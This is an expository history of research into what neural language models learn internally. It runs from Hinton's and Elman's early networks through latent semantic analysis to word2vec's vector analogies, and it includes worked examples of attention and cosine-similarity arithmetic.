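# How researchers came to understand the learned representations of neural language models

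## Word vectors, attention heads and what counts as understanding them

A neural language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict words, using either the words before them or the words on both sides. Translation systems and chatbots now run on such models. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and makes its predictions by multiplying and adding these lists. Training produces the numbers without anyone writing them in, so a company can build and sell a model without knowing what any of them stand for.

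Researchers have tried since the 1980s to find out what the learned representations of neural language models encode. They began with networks that had vocabularies of a few dozen words, and they now study models with many billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### Learning by prediction

An n-gram model, the older way to predict the next word, stores how often each word followed each short run of words, usually two, in a body of text. Most possible runs never appear in the text, and for those the model must fall back on shorter runs. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, calculated that a full table of ten-word sequences from a 100,000-word vocabulary would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

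Their network instead gave each word a vector of 30, 60 or 100 numbers. This vector, called a word vector or word embedding, is the same in every sentence. The network uses the vectors of the last few words to compute the probability that each word in the vocabulary comes next. Similar vectors lead to similar probabilities, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also makes a sentence about a dog running in a room more likely, provided that corresponding words, such as "cat" and "dog" or "bedroom" and "room", have similar vectors.

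Training starts with random vectors and adjusts them to reduce prediction errors. Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* illustrates this with a line by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things", and a network that takes in two words at a time. When the input is "freedom depends", the right answer is "upon". Suppose the network gives "upon" a probability of 0.02. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the penalty, then moves each one a small step that way. The parameters include the numbers in the vectors for "freedom" and "depends". If the network gives "upon" a probability of 0.05 on the next pass, the penalty falls to 3.0. The input then shifts by one word, to "depends upon". Bengio and colleagues trained a network this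 way on 14 million words of news text, going through the text five times, which took about three weeks on 40 processors.

No step in this procedure involves a label. Nobody marks "dog" as a noun or an animal, because the text supplies the answer to each prediction as well as the input. The positions within a vector have no names either, and there is a mathematical reason for that. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that when a vector x passes only through matrix multiplication, one can rotate every vector with a matrix O and undo the rotation in the next matrix W:

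(xO)(O⁻¹W) = xW

Rotating all the word vectors of the 2003 network leaves its output unchanged if the weights that multiply them are adjusted to match. The rotation changes the numbers in the vectors, so the seventh number in the vector for "dog" has no fixed meaning. (This argument fails where a network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and single positions there are more likely to mean something by themselves.) Rotation preserves the distances and angles between vectors, which is one reason researchers compare vectors with each other, as in the well-known result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

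Bengio and colleagues listed interpretation as future work and suggested starting with vectors of only two numbers, which are easy to plot.

### Hidden states

The same list includes a weakness of the model, which gives a word with several senses only one vector. The river and money senses of "bank" therefore share one point in the space. Later networks compute a new vector for each word in its context. This vector is called a hidden state, and a network with many layers computes one at every layer for every position in the text.

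In a transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, the first hidden state is the word vector together with some information about the word's position. Each layer then computes two more vectors and adds them to the hidden state. One comes from attention and carries information from other positions. The other comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Because attention brings in context, "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" start from the same word vector but end up with different hidden states. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

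### The arithmetic of attention

An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between word positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn every hidden state into three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value.

1. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it may draw from: it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of d, the count of numbers in a key.
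2. It applies softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. None is negative, and they sum to one.
3. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the products together.

In symbols, with q, k and v for query, key and value, the weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

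and the result for position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

In the phrase "the river bank", an attention head processing "bank" might have the query (2, 0, 1, 0). The vectors in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones. Each key has four numbers, so the head divides the dot product of the query and each key by √4 = 2.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
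|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (10, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The weighted sum of the values is

0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (10, 0) = (2.54, 6.74)

If the first number stood for money and the second for water, the head would have moved "bank" much closer to water. In a real model, no one knows beforehand what the numbers stand for. A final matrix converts the result back to the length of the hidden state, and the layer adds it to the hidden state of "bank".

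In GPT models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, while in BERT, another early transformer model, it also draws on later ones. No one specifies what each head does in either case. The heads' matrices start out random, like the word vectors, and training adjusts both to reduce the same penalty.

Researchers can easily inspect attention weights by printing them as a grid of words against words, but the weights are only half of the computation. If the value for "river" were (0, 0.1), its weight would still be 0.665, but the head would pass on almost nothing about the river. Ferrando and colleagues give this as the reason some analysts measure the size of the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone.

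### Three grades of understanding

A researcher with access to a trained model can read every number in it, but it is hard to say what the numbers do. Claims about what they do come in three grades, each of which needs different evidence.

A description is a finding that an internal vector or attention head correlates with something people recognise. Researchers usually look for such correlations in language models with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's internal vectors. They run sentences through the finished model, store the hidden states from one layer, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest, leaving the model itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on image networks and compared their probes to thermometers that measure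 the temperature in many places at once. For language, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two groups who tested word vectors in 2015.

A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Probes can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across its layers while the network's weights were still random.

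In a causal test, researchers change an internal part of a network and check whether the output changes as predicted. One way to do this is ablation, which means removing or overwriting the part. Ferrando and colleagues describe several methods, including setting the part's output to zero, replacing it with an average over many inputs, and copying in what the same part computed for a different input. They illustrate the last with the phrases "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying a vector from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Researchers also used ablation to test induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict that what followed it then will follow it again.

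Causal tests can also mislead. If a component's output is replaced with zeros, later layers may receive an input that the network never normally produces, and the damage may then come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the component. A test can also make a component look dispensable when later parts compensate for its removal.

A derivation explains why training on text produces the structure in the first place. Theorists start from the statistics of text and the penalty that training reduces, then work out what structure a language model should learn before anyone trains it. Ferrando and colleagues cite one attempt, by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, which attributes the tendency of concepts to lie along directions largely to next-word prediction and to biases in the training method. A derivation holds only as far as its assumptions do, and theorists usually have to simplify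 the network or the text to get one.

Researchers may reach the three grades at different times, so the date of "understanding" depends on which grade one means. A description might come ten years before a derivation, for example.

### Two questions, and the dates behind them

The history of this work raises two questions. Did each result lead researchers to look for the next, or did they find the main results by accident while looking for something else? And did this understanding come before or after the transformer's practical success?

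It matters what researchers were looking for when they made a finding, though a planned measurement can also reveal an unexpected pattern. Alain and Bengio set out to measure how well each layer of a network separates classes of images. They were surprised at how steadily the separation improved from layer to layer, because training puts no direct pressure on the middle layers to separate the classes.

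Answering the second question requires a date for the success, and there are several candidates. The earliest is June 2017, though that success was only in machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reported a score of 28.4 BLEU for translation from English to German, over 2 points better than any earlier system. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.) For English to French, it reported 41.8 after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics processors.

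In 2018 the transformer spread to language tasks in general. Researchers first trained a model on plain text, then adapted it to each task with a little labelled data. OpenAI released GPT in June and reported record results on three tests of commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, which it attributed mostly to training on unlabelled text. Google's BERT followed in October. *BERT* (2018) reported results on eleven tasks and a score of 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits these two models and ELMo, from the same year, with revolutionising the field.

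OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. The users of such models were mostly researchers and developers until OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022.

The choice among these dates can reverse the answer. A 2019 study of BERT's attention heads came after the transformer's success if success means translation scores or BERT itself, but before it if success means GPT-3 or a product for the general public. Nobody could examine a transformer's heads before the transformer existed, so every finding about them comes after the first date, and the order is in question only for the later dates. By contrast, researchers had about thirty years to study learned word vectors before the transformer existed.

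## Early inspection of learned representations, 1973 to 2003

Back-propagation computes how much each of a network's weights contributed to its errors. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that it could train hidden units, which lie between the input and the output and whose values the training data does not specify. The paper also explains what the hidden units of two trained networks had learned, so researchers began inspecting such networks at about the same time they began training them.

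One of the two networks classified rows of six binary digits as symmetrical or asymmetrical. In each of its two hidden units, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row produced a total of zero and left both units off. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives every pattern of three digits a different sum, so no asymmetrical row could total zero. Such a row instead switched on one of the two units, which suppressed the output. This account covers all 64 possible inputs, and few later explanations of a network have been as complete.

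### Hinton's family trees

The second network, which Hinton (1986) describes at greater length in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact had three terms, such as a person, "has-aunt" and the aunt, and the network had to supply the third from the first two. This network came closer to language than the first because its task resembles predicting the next word, with a vocabulary of 24 people and 12 relationships.

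Each person had one input unit, which was on for that person and off for everyone else, so the input did not make Colin more similar to his sister Charlotte than to any Italian. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. With only six hidden units for 24 people, the network could not give each person a separate one. It had to describe each person by a combination of six numbers, which was in effect a word vector.

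Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and then drew the weights from each person to each of the six units. Three of the units were easy to read:

- Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians.
- Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

The inputs included none of these properties. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same vector as the Italian in the same position in the other tree.

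None of the six units representing the first person encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. The network had learned the distinctions that improved its predictions, which were not always the ones most obvious to a person.

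Hinton reduced every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, a technique called weight decay, "to make it easier to interpret the weights". Weights that did little to lower the error shrank towards zero, and the large ones that remained showed what the network relied on. Without weight decay, the network reached negligible error after 573 passes through the facts, but Hinton ran it for 1,500 passes with weight decay to get the weights he published.

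Hinton tested the network on the four facts left out of training. He trained it twice from different random weights, and it got all four right the first time and three the second. This small test suggests that the features helped the network generalise. The reading of the units is still a description, since he did not change a unit to see which answers changed. He also had no derivation, and wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should be used to generalise and could only show sensible results in particular domains.

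In a later review, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton described a major goal of the field as getting internal units to come to represent important features of the task. Researchers had to look inside a network to find out whether they had met that goal.

### Elman's recurrent networks

Hinton's network took in a fixed number of terms, but sentences vary in length. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and copies its hidden state back in as extra input at the next step. The hidden state therefore depends on the current word and those before it.

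For his main experiment with words, Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. As in Hinton's network, each word had its own input unit. The network had 150 hidden units, and it learned to predict the next word in six passes through the text. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden state at every word. He averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar vectors first.

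The tree had one large branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they needed a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, humans were separate from animals, and large animals from small ones. Elman's main purpose in inspecting the representations was to find out whether a network could learn such classes from word order alone. He had built the classes into the data himself, using a program that generated sentences from templates such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. Unlike anyone studying ordinary text, he therefore knew in advance which classes a successful network would learn.

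Elman acknowledged a second problem in a footnote and credited Tony Plate with pointing it out. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words. Averaging each word's hidden states could therefore give two nouns similar vectors even in an untrained network. Elman recommended checking the result by clustering the individual hidden states. Researchers encountered the same problem decades later, when probes succeeded on networks with random weights.

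Clustering also doesn't show how the network keeps track of a sentence while processing it. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) addressed that question. Elman noted a tendency to feel that distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units, could not be analysed. His new network had 70 hidden units and processed sentences with relative clauses, some nested inside others. It failed to learn when training included complex sentences from the start, so Elman began with simple ones and raised the share of complex sentences in stages to 75 percent.

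To follow the hidden state, he used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In effect it rotates the axes, so it can find a pattern that no single unit displays. Elman ran pairs of sentences such as these through the trained network:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
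- boys who boys chase chase boy

In both sentences, the same three words separate the first noun from the main verb, which must agree with it in number. On the second principal component, the paths of the two sentences diverged at the first noun and stayed apart through the relative clause. They converged at the main verb, after which the network no longer needed to track whether the subject was singular or plural. Neither sentence had appeared in training.

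Other components distinguished subjects from objects and showed how deeply a clause was nested, though this information degraded after about three levels. The hidden state carried the subject's number (singular or plural) for exactly as long as the task required. This is consistent with the network using it to choose the verb, but the analysis, though again aimed at interpretation, was still descriptive. A causal test would have required changing that component and observing the effect on the prediction.

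### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows each input symbol. Some researchers trained recurrent networks on strings produced by a known automaton and looked for the automaton's states among the network's hidden states. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) found that a network of Elman's type could learn to recognise the strings of one such automaton perfectly. Clusters of the network's hidden states carried information about the whole path taken so far. According to Elman, later work by the same researchers found that the clusters matched the automaton's states but also kept finer distinctions the task did not require.

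In 1992, C. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted an automaton from a trained network. Their method divides the range of each hidden unit into intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. It then runs strings through the network and records which box leads to which.

In an invented example, a network with two hidden units reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is even. Splitting each unit's range at 0.5 divides the space of hidden activations into four boxes. The network starts at (0.1, 0.9), moves to (0.8, 0.2) after the first one, and returns to the starting box, at (0.2, 0.8), after the second. If a zero always leaves it in the same box, the network visits only two boxes, which are the automaton's two states, "even" and "odd". The last step is to merge any states that behave identically.

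Christian Omlin and Giles developed the method further in a 1996 paper on extracting rules from recurrent networks. The sole purpose of this work was interpretation, and the extracted automaton could be tested more strictly than a cluster diagram because it classifies every string. Giles and colleagues reported that in many cases the automaton classified new strings better than the network it came from. That is useful to someone who wants the grammar, but it also means that the automaton corrected some of the network's errors and so did not describe the network exactly. The method is also limited by the number of boxes, since dividing the range of each of 70 units into ten intervals would give 10⁷⁰ of them.

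In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the work of Hinton, Elman, Giles and Omlin as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms. They also liken automata extraction to the search for circuits in large language models. The four earlier researchers did this work before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

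### Word meaning from counts

Other researchers derived word vectors from text without using neural networks. They relied on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris set out the idea in 1954, and J. R. Firth wrote its best-known statement in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, applied the idea to searching documents. It starts with a table X that has a row for each word and a column for each document, filled with weighted counts. Singular value decomposition factors the table, and the method keeps only the k strongest dimensions:

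X ≈ UₖSₖVₖᵀ

Each row of UₖSₖ is the vector for one word. "Doctor" and "physician" may rarely appear in the same article, but both appear in articles that mention patients and hospitals, so the compression brings their vectors closer together.

In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais applied latent semantic analysis to about 4.6 million words of an encyclopedia and tested it on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. For each question they chose the option, out of four, whose vector was closest to that of the given word. This method answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly, almost the same as the average for applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges. Accuracy was highest with around 300 dimensions and much lower with very few or nearly all of the dimensions.

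Deerwester and colleagues wanted better search results, and Landauer and Dumais wanted to explain how people learn so many words from reading. Neither aim required interpreting individual dimensions. Still, the vectors were easier to understand than a neural network's representations, because the result of the decomposition is mathematically defined in advance. For any number of dimensions k, it gives the k-dimensional approximation to the table with the smallest squared error.

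Psychologists had worked with vectors for concepts even earlier. In 1973 David Rumelhart, later the first author of the back-propagation paper, and Adele Abrahamson proposed a model of how people solve analogies. They placed animals in a space with three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness, which an earlier study had obtained from people's similarity judgments. To complete "a is to b as c is to ?", a person should look for the point that forms a parallelogram with the other three:

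d = c + b − a

Suppose animals have invented coordinates for size and ferocity, with rabbit at (1, 1), horse at (8, 2) and cat at (2, 6). The step from rabbit to horse is (7, 1), and the same step from cat leads to (9, 7), the ideal answer to "rabbit is to horse as cat is to ?". Tiger, at (8, 9), is 2.2 units from that point, and cow, at (8, 1), is 6.1 units away. In the model, the probability of choosing an answer falls exponentially with its distance from the ideal point, so most people should choose tiger. Rumelhart and Abrahamson asked people to rank four possible answers, and the rankings largely followed the distances.

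The analogy test that made word2vec, a 2013 program for learning word vectors, famous uses the same arithmetic. But the 1973 model was about human reasoning and its vectors came from human judgments, so it gave no reason to expect the same geometry in vectors learned from text. Hinton's family-tree network contained something close to that geometry. If one unit separates the English from the Italians and the others treat matching people alike, then the difference between an English person's vector and the matching Italian's is roughly the same for every pair. Hinton asked whether the network would generalise from one family to the other by analogy, but he did not subtract the vectors.

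### Bengio and colleagues: word vectors for prediction

In 2003, Bengio and colleagues brought the network approach to ordinary text with their language model. They described learning distributed representations for symbols as an old idea and credited it to Hinton and Elman. They added scale and a statistical model of word sequences. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of English, their network combined with an n-gram model reached a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model alone.

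In the first version of the paper, from 2000, Bengio and colleagues also compared learned vectors with vectors from counts. They counted how often each word occurred in about 9,000 common contexts and compressed the counts to 30 numbers per word by singular value decomposition. With these vectors held fixed, the network's perplexity was 345.8, hardly better than the n-gram model's 348. When training also adjusted the vectors, perplexity fell to 265. The comparison used plain frequencies, so it left open whether better-weighted counts would have done as well.

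Both papers attribute the improvement to similar words having similar vectors. This was an expectation that neither paper checked by listing a word's nearest neighbours or plotting the vectors. The evidence that the vectors captured similarity was indirect and came from the lower perplexity.

For Bengio and colleagues, interpretation was at most a later goal. Their 2000 paper closes by saying that looking at the learned features "should help understand" the model "and improve it". Their 2003 paper lists interpretation fifth among six ideas for future work, after several ways to make the network faster. They added that more meaningful representations would probably require large training corpora, especially for longer vectors.

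## The discovery of word analogies, 2008 to 2020

Bengio and colleagues expected similar words to have similar vectors, but they did not publish a list of any word's nearest neighbours. Collobert and Weston (2008) published such lists for five words in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*. They wanted to improve programs that label the words in a sentence, especially with who did what to whom. People have to label the training text for these programs by hand, so there is little of it, and Collobert and Weston also trained their network on 631 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia.

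On this text, the network took in 11 words at a time and gave each such window a score. Each training step compared the score f(s) of a real window with the score f(s′) of a copy in which a random word replaced the middle one. The penalty was

max(0, 1 − f(s) + f(s′))

If the real window scored 0.7 and the altered copy 0.2, the penalty was 0.5. The penalty was zero when the real window scored at least 1 higher than the altered copy. This method took less computation than calculating a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

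After about a week of training on one computer, each of the 30,000 most common words had a vector of 50 numbers. The nearest neighbours of "France" were "Spain" and "Italy", and those of "Xbox" were "PlayStation" and "Dreamcast", two other games consoles. "Reddish" was next to "yellowish" and "greenish". Even "scratched", one of the rarest words in the vocabulary, was close to "smashed" and "ripped". When the labelling network shared these vectors, its error rate on the who-did-what task fell from 17.3 to 14.3 percent.

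The lists were a descriptive by-product of the work on labelling. Collobert and Weston chose the five words themselves and did not score the overall quality of the vectors. The paper won an award ten years later, and Facebook (2018), where both researchers then worked, noted that the paper's ideas had taken several years to become mainstream.

### An unpublished result

In July 2008, a researcher at Brown University who had heard Hinton lecture asked to see his word vectors. Hinton's network had learned these vectors, each made of 100 numbers, for about 17,000 words by predicting the next word. Hinton wrote that his group had looked at the vectors but could not understand the individual features, unlike those in his 1986 family-tree network. He later put the exchange on his website.

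However, the network could "do analogies in a very dumb way". To answer "A is to B as C is to ?", it subtracted the vector for A from the vector for B, added the vector for C, and found the word with the closest vector to the result, excluding A, B and C. For "is", "was" and "are", it gave "were". Hinton described the method in two sentences and gave one example. He published the emails with the remark that anyone with a good idea should publish it.

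### Analogies in a recurrent network

The published discovery came five years later. Tomas Mikolov, a doctoral student in Brno, had trained recurrent networks that predicted words much better than n-gram models did. During an internship at Microsoft Research, he began to examine their word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the vectors were "surprisingly good" at capturing regularities in grammar and meaning.

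In symbols, the hidden state s of this recurrent network is

s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t−1))

Here w(t) is a list of zeros with a single one, at the place reserved for the current word. Multiplying it by the matrix U picks out one column of U, and that column is the word's vector. The researchers found that the difference between "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between "car" and "cars". They therefore answered "a is to b as c is to ?" by computing

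y = b − a + c

This is the arithmetic of the 1973 parallelogram model, which the paper does not cite. The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Take "man is to woman as king is to ?", with invented vectors of three numbers. (The researchers first scaled every vector to length one, a step that this example leaves out.)

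y = king − man + woman = (8, 3, 4) − (1, 3, 6) + (1, 1, 7) = (8, 1, 5)

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to y |
|---|---|---|
| king | (8, 3, 4) | 0.972 |
| queen | (7, −2, 5) | 0.943 |
| prince | (6, 4, 3) | 0.904 |
| woman | (1, 1, 7) | 0.649 |
| man | (1, 3, 6) | 0.637 |

The closest word is "king", which is already in the question. If the search skips the three words in the question, as Hinton's did, the answer is "queen".

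To measure how often the method worked, the researchers wrote 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to ?". The method got 34.7 percent right using vectors of 640 numbers from a single network, and 39.6 percent using a composite of several networks, with 1,600 numbers per word. Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. Latent semantic analysis, trained on the same 320 million words of broadcast news, got 16.5 percent at best. The composite did much better on verbs (62 percent) than on adjectives (24 percent).

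The researchers also tested relations of meaning, such as the one between "clothing" and "shirt". The task was to rank word pairs by how well they fitted a relation. The composite vectors' rankings correlated at 0.275 with the correct ones, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system, though nobody had trained the vectors for this task. Mikolov and colleagues called both results surprising byproducts of training a network to predict text, but the results were descriptive and did not come from causal tests.

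Mikolov described the discovery about ten years later, in an interview for TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*. His supervisor at Microsoft, Geoffrey Zweig, sometimes doubted that neural networks were the future of language modelling, and Mikolov wanted to impress him. He tested adding and subtracting word vectors on his own, then asked Zweig which word would be closest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Zweig thought the idea rather silly, so Mikolov took him to his computer and showed him that the answer was "queen". Zweig then tried verb tenses and plurals, some of which worked.

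By this account, Mikolov tried the arithmetic on purpose, but he used vectors from a network built for prediction and had no theoretical reason to expect it to work. In the same interview, he listed questions the result had raised, such as why the structure was linear and why one should add vectors rather than multiply them. Other researchers did not believe the result at first. In IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021), he recalled that once they accepted it, they told him he had been "just lucky".

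### Word2vec

Mikolov then moved to Google. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) set out to "maximize accuracy of these vector operations" with new kinds of network, which became known as word2vec after the program that Google released to train them.

The new networks had no nonlinear hidden layer, because that layer accounted for most of the computation. Suppose a network like that of Bengio and colleagues takes in ten words, with 100 numbers per word, and has 500 hidden units. It has 10 × 100 × 500 = 500,000 connections between the word vectors and the hidden units, and training uses all of them at every step. Without the hidden layer, a network that takes in eight words needs 8 × 100 numbers for the input. With a vocabulary of a million words arranged as a binary tree about 20 branches deep, the output adds 100 × 20,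 for a total of 2,800.

The paper describes two networks:

- The continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW, averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap, and predicts the missing word from the average.
- The skip-gram model does the reverse, using one word to predict each of the words around it, up to ten places away.

Neither model uses the order of the surrounding words. Mikolov told TU Delft that he had known since his master's thesis, begun in 2006, that a simple model could learn good word vectors. He thought it rather silly to train a full language model and then keep only its first matrix.

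Mikolov and colleagues noted that researchers had usually judged vectors by looking at a table of similar words. They wrote a larger analogy test, with 8,869 semantic questions of five types and 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types. The semantic questions covered capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and family words such as "brother" and "sister". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so synonyms were marked wrong.

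They then compared four networks that had the same 320 million words of training text and 640 numbers per word:

| Network | Semantic questions correct | Syntactic questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward, like Bengio's | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The recurrent network had taken about eight weeks to train on one processor. Skip-gram trained on more text, 783 million words, in about three days on one processor, and CBOW took about one day. A larger skip-gram model, trained on six billion words, correctly answered 66 percent of the semantic questions and 65 percent of the syntactic ones.

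All four networks were trained on the same text, so the large differences in their scores show that the geometry of word vectors depends on the training method as well as on the language. The scores are weaker evidence that the geometry arises by itself, because the researchers were now choosing models for their performance on analogies. However, they argued in a later paper that even recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, improved on analogies with more data.

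That later paper, by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, appeared at the end of 2013 and introduced negative sampling, a cheaper way to train skip-gram. Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the central word and u for when it is a neighbour. For a central word w, a real neighbour c and k words n₁ to nₖ drawn at random, training increases

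log σ(v_w · u_c) + Σᵢ log σ(−v_w · u_nᵢ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12. Training therefore raises the dot product for pairs of words that occur together and lowers it for random pairs. For large bodies of text, two to five random words per real neighbour were enough.

The program also skipped most occurrences of very common words, since almost every word appears near "the". If a word made up a fraction f of the text, the program discarded each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t was about 0.00001. For a word that made up 1 percent of the text, it skipped about 97 percent of the occurrences. This made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words.

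With phrases treated as single words, the best model correctly answered 72 percent of a new set of questions, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to ?". The answer is another ice hockey team, the Toronto Maple Leafs. The paper also listed the nearest neighbours of uncommon words. In a published set of vectors made with Collobert and Weston's method, the nearest words to "graffiti" were "cheesecake", "gossip" and "dioramas", while skip-gram gave "spray paint", a misspelling of "graffiti", and "taggers". Mikolov and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to their training data of about 30 billion words, a hundred to a thousand times more than earlier work typically used.

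### Why word2vec spread

ICLR, a new machine learning conference, rejected the first word2vec paper in 2013, although Mikolov estimated that the conference accepted about 70 percent of submissions that year. One reviewer complained that the model ignored word order. Google considered the code a competitive advantage and at first refused to release it. Mikolov told TU Delft that the paper went unnoticed for six months, until Google published the code around August 2013 and interest "skyrocketed". Ruder (2017), in *Word embeddings in 2017*, likewise attributed word2vec's impact mainly to its software.

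Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, asked why people cited word2vec so often when it was "not the first, last or best" work on its subject. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that a new approach attracts followers if it has some promising early successes and leaves them plenty to do. The "queen" example provided the success, and anyone could download the program and reproduce it. The results were far from perfect, which left room for improvements. Church added that most of the papers citing word2vec used it in a minor role, to turn words into numbers for some other neural network.

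Strohmaier argues in *10 Years of word2vec* that word2vec's creators cared first about practical applications and did not expect the vectors to reflect every regularity of meaning. He also found that citations of earlier work declined. One word2vec paper had over 37,000 citations, while an important source for it had 1,216. In 2023 the second word2vec paper won the Test of Time Award from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. CIIRC (2023), the Czech institute where Mikolov then worked, credited the paper with laying foundations for ChatGPT. The citations and the award are evidence of how useful word2vec was, but they do not establish how well the analogies worked.

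### Leaving out the words in the question

Both word2vec papers state that the search discards the words in the question. The recurrent-network paper does not mention this step. In his later account of the discovery, Mikolov explained that without it "you would often end where you started".

Some arithmetic shows why. When all vectors have length one, the cosine similarity between a word x and king − man + woman is proportional to

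cos(x, king) + cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man)

Church published these three numbers for the top ten answers from vectors that Google had trained on news text. For "queen" the sum is 0.65 + 0.32 − 0.17 = 0.80, and for the next answer, "monarch", it is 0.64 + 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.70. Most of the score for "queen" comes from its similarity to "king". In the score for "king" itself, the first term is 1, so "queen" could score higher only if the similarity of "king" to "man" exceeded its similarity to "woman" by more than 0.20. In practice "king" scores highest and "queen" comes second. Huber explained this in a blog post for the Netherlands eScience Center and called the usual demonstration cheating.

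In 2016, Tal Linzen compared the full method with a shortcut that ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. The shortcut did well on plurals, because the nearest neighbour of a noun is often its own plural. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the step from singular to plural is the same for every noun. Linzen also ran the questions backwards. If a relation were a constant step, accuracy should be the same in both directions, but it often differed.

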